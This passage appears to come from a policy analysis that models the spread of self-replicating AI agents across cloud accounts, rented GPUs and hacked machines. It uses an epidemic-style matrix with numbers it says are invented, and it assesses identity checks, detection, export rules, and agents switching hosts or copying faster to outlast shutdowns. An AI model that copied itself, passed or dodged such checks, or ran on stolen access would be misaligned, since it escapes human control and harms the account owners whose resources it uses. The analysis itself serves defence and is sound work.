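Identity and payment checks at cloud providers are susceptibility control. They lower the chance that an attempt on a cloud account succeeds, wherever it comes from, so they shrink the cloud row of K. Finding and closing accounts is infectivity control, because it shortens the life of the copies running there. Each of those copies then starts fewer copies of every type, which shrinks the cloud column. The required fraction is the same for both, as it was for vaccinating or treating cattle.

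A check shrinks the row in proportion to the drop in success rate only if the number of attempts stays the same. Suppose a copy makes three attempts to open a cloud account, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, which gives 0.9 new copies. A stricter check that lowers the chance to 20 per cent reduces this to 0.6. If failures have no consequences, the copy can make four or five attempts instead and get back to about 0.9. Checks therefore work better when each failure uses up the copy's money or time, or gives the provider something to recognise next time, such as a payment card.

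Identity checks may be an obstacle at present. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists them among the few steps of self-copying that AI models still failed. Payment checks are weaker. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that obtaining cryptocurrency is almost the same as obtaining resources, because it is easy to exchange for goods and services. In June 2026, US regulators proposed identity checks by the issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN and Banking Agencies Propose Customer Identification Program Rule for Stablecoin Issuers*, the checks would cover people who deal directly with an issuer, but not everyone who later holds the coins. An agent that earned stablecoins from a third party could spend them without going through the issuer's check, so the company renting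 out the GPU would have to do the checking.

### What providers and rental markets do now

Large cloud providers ration their GPUs. Saturn Cloud, a vendor in this market, reports that customers of Amazon's cloud who want H100 GPUs often have to explain their purpose in a support request and wait days or weeks. At specialist GPU companies, often called neoclouds, a customer can sign up, add a payment method and start a GPU within minutes. Most neoclouds belong to type 2, the rental markets. Some suppliers ask for much more. Edgevana's *Export-compliance KYC* is a form that asks business customers for their company details, anyone who owns 25 per cent or more, the hardware they want and what they will use it for. (KYC stands for "know your customer", the banking term for such checks.)

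None of this affects an agent that uses somebody else's account. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the victims' expense. Google's researchers found cases with charges above $100,000 in a day, and bills of up to $1 million before the attackers lost access. A copy running on stolen access is type 3, like one on a hacked rental machine, because it never passed a sign-up check.

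Such thefts can show up as a sudden jump in the bill. A copy that rented one A100 would add $36 a day, about a three-thousandth of a $100,000 daily charge, so a provider that watched only for large jumps would miss it.

Neoclouds also have trouble keeping intruders out. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, tested 32 clusters of machines from 25 providers between April and July 2026. They looked only for publicly known weaknesses and still found simple failures, including a chain of them that would have let one customer run programs on another's machines. The providers fixed the problems or confirmed in writing that they had. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever expects that the next agents to escape control will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. The only evidence he offered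 was the weakness of neocloud security, which the tests support.

An agent that breaks into a rental company's machines bypasses the rental market, so hardening a rental company involves two separate jobs. Checking customers shrinks the rental row of K, while keeping intruders out shrinks part of the row for other machines.

### Customer-identification rules in late 2026

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that cloud providers verify their foreign customers. EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* explains that the duty would also bind the providers' foreign resellers, and that the rule defines cloud services broadly. The rule would thus reach small customers as well as large ones. Providers would have to record names, addresses, payment cards, cryptocurrency wallets and internet addresses.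 The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected that this would endanger customers' privacy. Its *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* notes that providers would also have to ask American customers to prove they are American. AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

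Other proposals focus on very large customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would have providers verify only customers whose computing power exceeds a threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests extending the government's record-keeping to domestic customers above the same high threshold, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make providers everywhere refuse unverified customers above a threshold. All three deal mainly with training powerful models, and an agent that rents one GPU at a time falls far below any such threshold.

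The rule that did take effect has the same gap. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to export advanced chips if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. An A100 counts for about 5,000 units, so the threshold is about 2,400 A100s. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November 2026.

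Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether any of their customers are companies of this kind. If a data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These questions concern where a company has its headquarters, so they would not flag an agent posing as a small American business. An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires buyers of certain chips in China to screen their remote users, also to keep out prohibited parties.

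The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would give the government clearer authority over remote use of chips, but by mid-November it had not passed the Senate (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*). Nvidia has meanwhile stopped selling to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. It also requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but this does not help anyone find out what is running on them.

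### An invented matrix

The numbers in the next table are invented, because nobody has measured enough of the real ones.

| New copies on | Started by one copy on a cloud account | Started by one copy on a rented GPU | Started by one copy on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Rented GPUs | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Other machines | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

No host type can sustain the spread alone, since the diagonal entries are all below 1, but together they can, because R0 is 1.21. Blocking 17.6 per cent of copies at every supplier and every machine owner would be enough to stop the spread.

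One copy on a cloud account starts 0.8 cloud copies directly. It also leads to 1.5 copies on rented GPUs and 0.5 on other machines, counting all the chains that run through those two types before the agent gets back to a cloud account. These start another 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7 cloud copies, so T for cloud accounts is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5.

| Hardened hosts | T | Required fraction |
|---|---|---|
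| Cloud accounts | 1.5 | 33% |
| Rented GPUs | 2.125 | 53% |
| Cloud accounts and rented GPUs | 1.24 | 19% of each |
| Other machines | none | cannot work |

Hardening only the other machines cannot stop the spread, because cloud accounts and rented GPUs have a joint growth factor of 1.16 and so form a reservoir that can sustain it without them. Whether it is cheaper to harden cloud accounts by 33 per cent or both markets by 19 per cent depends on prices, as it did with cattle and deer.

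Cloud providers could also reach the threshold by shutting copies down sooner. If a copy on a cloud account lasts nine days on average, providers would have to reduce this to less than six. To do so, they would have to find at least 5.6 per cent of the running copies each day, on top of those that stop for other reasons. Rental companies would have to reduce the average from nine days to 4.2, which means finding at least 12.5 per cent a day. A company that combines checks with detection needs less of each. For example, a cloud provider that turned away 19 per cent of copies and shortened the life of the rest by 19 per cent would bring T just below 1.

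### If agents spread well on other machines

Both one-sided strategies leave the other machines alone, so the last entry of the matrix, 0.5, matters most. The table changes only that entry.

| Copies on other machines that one such copy starts | R0 | Cloud alone | Rental alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 33% | 53% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 47% | 73% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 1.27 | 68% | cannot work | 36% |
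| 0.95 | 1.28 | cannot work | cannot work | 49% |
| 1 | 1.29 | cannot work | cannot work | cannot work |

At 0.9, cloud accounts and other machines have a joint growth factor of exactly 1, so even a perfect programme at rental companies would leave a constant number of copies. At 0.95, rented GPUs and other machines have a joint growth factor of exactly 1, so a perfect programme at cloud providers would fail in the same way. R0 hardly changes from one row to the next.

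The laboratory evidence on agents cannot distinguish between these rows. If a copy found ten suitable machines in its lifetime, the success rate in Palisade Research's strictest test would give an entry of about 0.6, but given the uncertainty in that rate, the entry could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.

Rental companies can reduce this entry because they own some of the machines that agents break into. Suppose that 40 per cent of the copies on other machines run on hardware that belongs to rental companies, and that these companies block the same fraction of break-ins as of bad customers. If the last entry is 0.5, this lowers the required fraction only from 53 to 48 per cent. If the entry is 0.9, a strategy that could not have worked now requires 57 per cent. The better agents are at spreading through break-ins, the more a rental company achieves by fixing the kind of failure that Nanos, Harshe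 and Bhatt found.

### Displacement

The calculations so far assume that a blocked copy disappears. To allow for blocked copies that start on another type of host instead, we can count cloud-bound copies, those that would have started on a cloud account without any hardening. In the original matrix, one copy on a cloud account leads to 1.5 further cloud-bound copies, and one on a rented GPU leads to 1.22. Both numbers include direct copies and those made through rented GPUs and other machines.

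Let v be the fraction of cloud-bound copies that providers block, and d the share of the blocked copies that end up running on a rented GPU. Spread stops when

(1 - v) × 1.5 + v × d × 1.22 < 1.

If half of the blocked copies end up on rented GPUs instead, each blocked copy still leads to 0.61 cloud-bound copies on average, and the fraction of cloud-bound copies that must be blocked to stop the spread rises from 33 to 56 per cent.

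| Blocked cloud copies that land on rented GPUs | Required fraction at cloud providers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 25% | 42% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 75% | 86% |
| above 82% | cannot work |

Above about 82 per cent, each blocked copy leads to more than one new copy bound for the cloud, so attempts would grow even against a provider that blocked every copy.

Displacement weakens a strategy of hardening only rental markets more than one of hardening only cloud providers, because each copy on a cloud account leads to 3.4 rental-bound copies. If a fifth of the blocked rental copies move to cloud accounts, the fraction that must be blocked to stop the spread rises from 53 to 78 per cent. If more than 30 per cent move, even blocking every rental-bound copy is not enough.

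Blocked copies can also move to other machines. In the original matrix, a copy there leads to only 0.89 cloud-bound copies, so cloud hardening could still work even if every blocked copy moved to such a machine. If the last entry is 0.9, however, a copy there leads to 8 cloud-bound copies, and cloud hardening fails once one blocked copy in eight moves there.

Nobody has measured how often blocked agents switch hosts, but there are reasons to expect it to be common. If a cloud provider rejects a copy's application without charging for it, the copy can still spend the money at a rental company a few minutes later. If money is the only limit on copying, nearly every blocked copy moves, and hardening only cloud providers does not stop the spread. Agents blocked by rental companies probably switch to cloud providers less often, since an agent that cannot pass a rental company's quick sign-up is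 unlikely to pass a review that takes days.

Detecting copies after they have paid pushes fewer of them to other providers than screening customers before they rent does. A copy that a provider shuts down on its third day has already spent its money on the rental, and it cannot move elsewhere unless it has kept a spare copy of itself.

### Partial participation

Hardening cloud providers or rental markets works only if enough companies take part. If participating companies host a share s of the copies on cloud accounts, they must block a fraction 0.333/s of the copies aimed at them to stop the spread. If they host 60 per cent, they must block 56 per cent. If they host less than a third, even perfect checks are not enough.

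Displacement between companies of the same type makes this worse. If half of the agents that participating cloud providers reject get in at providers that do not participate, perfect checks at companies with 60 per cent of the copies lower the cloud row by only 30 per cent, and the strategy fails.

Rental markets contain far more companies than the cloud business does. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, tracked 209 GPU providers and rated 84 of them, which they say cover 95 per cent of the market by volume. viabandwidth, a broader commercial index, lists 588 companies offering GPUs, of which only 157 run their own hardware on their own networks. Many of the others resell capacity, so the owner of the hardware may know the reseller but not the reseller's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that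 the November rule may force data centres to find out about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

An agreement among the 84 rated companies could fail to stop the spread, even though it would look nearly complete, because agents would collect wherever checks were weakest rather than in proportion to market share. If the companies outside the agreement hosted half of the rental copies, perfect checks at the 84 would block 50 per cent, less than the required 53 per cent. A rental company that wants anonymous customers also has a commercial reason to stay outside.

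The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* describes the industry's security efforts as fragmented and voluntary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that once a population of agents is running on many companies' machines, no single body has the authority to switch it off everywhere.

### How agents could adapt

Unlike cattle, which do not change their behaviour when the herd next door is vaccinated, an agent might respond to a shutdown by copying itself more often. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an experiment on this question, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automatic process regularly removes parts of it. If cloud providers cut the life of a copy from nine days to six, but the remaining copies made 50 per cent more attempts each day, the cloud column would not change.

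Copies on stolen machines can speed up their replication more easily than copies that have to save money to rent each new machine. Shortening copies' lifetimes should therefore be more effective on cloud accounts and rented GPUs than on other machines.

Agents' success rates can also rise, as they did in Anthropic's test with shared notes. If cloud providers harden by 40 per cent, more than the required 33, and agents then learn to pass the checks a quarter more often, the effective reduction falls to 25 per cent and the copies begin to multiply again. Providers can learn too, for example by recognising the weight file of a known agent, but they have to share what they learn, and an agent's copies probably share better than competing companies do.

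A required fraction calculated from K is therefore a minimum for the agents that existed when somebody measured K.

### Slowing the spread

Hardening can still be worthwhile if it falls short of the threshold. Suppose that cloud providers block 20 per cent of copies, rental companies do nothing, and no blocked copies move to rented GPUs. R0 falls from 1.21 to 1.08, so the number of copies doubles every 8.8 generations instead of every 3.6. Starting from 100 copies, twenty generations produce about 490 copies instead of 4,800. If half of the blocked copies move to rented GPUs, the figure is about 1,200, a quarter of the number without hardening.

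Weak hardening also makes a single escaped copy less likely to found a lasting population. With the same random variation as in the cattle example (a Poisson distribution), one copy on a cloud account has a 37 per cent chance of doing so without hardening, and a 17 per cent chance if 20 per cent of cloud copies are blocked and there is no displacement. This benefit is smaller if people keep launching new agents. With ten separate launches, the chance that at least one takes hold falls only from 99 to 84 per cent.

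The time gained helps if somebody uses it, for instance to repair the machines that agents are breaking into or to bring more rental companies into an agreement. If nobody does, the copies reach the same number later. They may also be harder to remove by then, because hardening one type of host changes where the copies are. In the original matrix, 12 per cent of copies end up on other machines. When cloud providers block a third of copies, that share rises to 17 per cent, and the owners of those machines are the least likely to be looking for copies.

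This argument is strongest for measures with few drawbacks, such as limits on how many GPUs a new account can rent. It is weaker for identity rules that burden every legitimate customer, because supporters would have to justify the loss of privacy even though the rules would only delay the spread.

### What each strategy needs

Hardening only cloud providers can stop the spread only if rented GPUs and other machines together cannot sustain the copies without the cloud, which in the invented matrix means that the last entry is below 0.95. Enough of the blocked agents must also fail to find another host. Suppose that participating companies host 80 per cent of cloud copies and block 90 per cent of those, so that 72 of every 100 cloud-bound copies fail at their first choice of provider. The table shows what happens to those 72 in two cases.

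| What happens to the blocked copies | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| They get in at another cloud provider | 20% | 20% |
| They move to rented GPUs | 40% | 30% |
| They move to other machines | 10% | 10% |
| They do not start anywhere | 30% | 40% |
| Cloud-bound copies that descend from one such copy | 1.05 | 0.96 |

Spread continues in case A, where 30 per cent of blocked copies fail to start anywhere, even though providers block more than twice the 33 per cent needed under the simple calculation. It stops in case B, which differs only in that 40 per cent do. Nobody has tried to measure this share.

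Hardening only rental markets has stricter conditions in this matrix. Cloud accounts and other machines must be unable to sustain the copies, which requires a last entry below 0.9, and at most 30 per cent of blocked copies can move to cloud accounts. The matrix gives cloud accounts the highest entry on the diagonal, 0.8 compared with 0.6 for rented GPUs, but what is known about current practice suggests that the reverse is closer to the truth, since large cloud providers already make customers wait for GPUs while rental companies let them in within minutes. If the two types were swapped in the matrix, hardening only rental markets would require 33 per cent and hardening only cloud providers 53 per cent.

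That would make rental companies the better place to start, but they are also the most numerous, and they have the most resellers and the weakest security. If a copy on a stolen machine can replace itself with another on a stolen machine, checks on paying customers cannot end the spread in either market.
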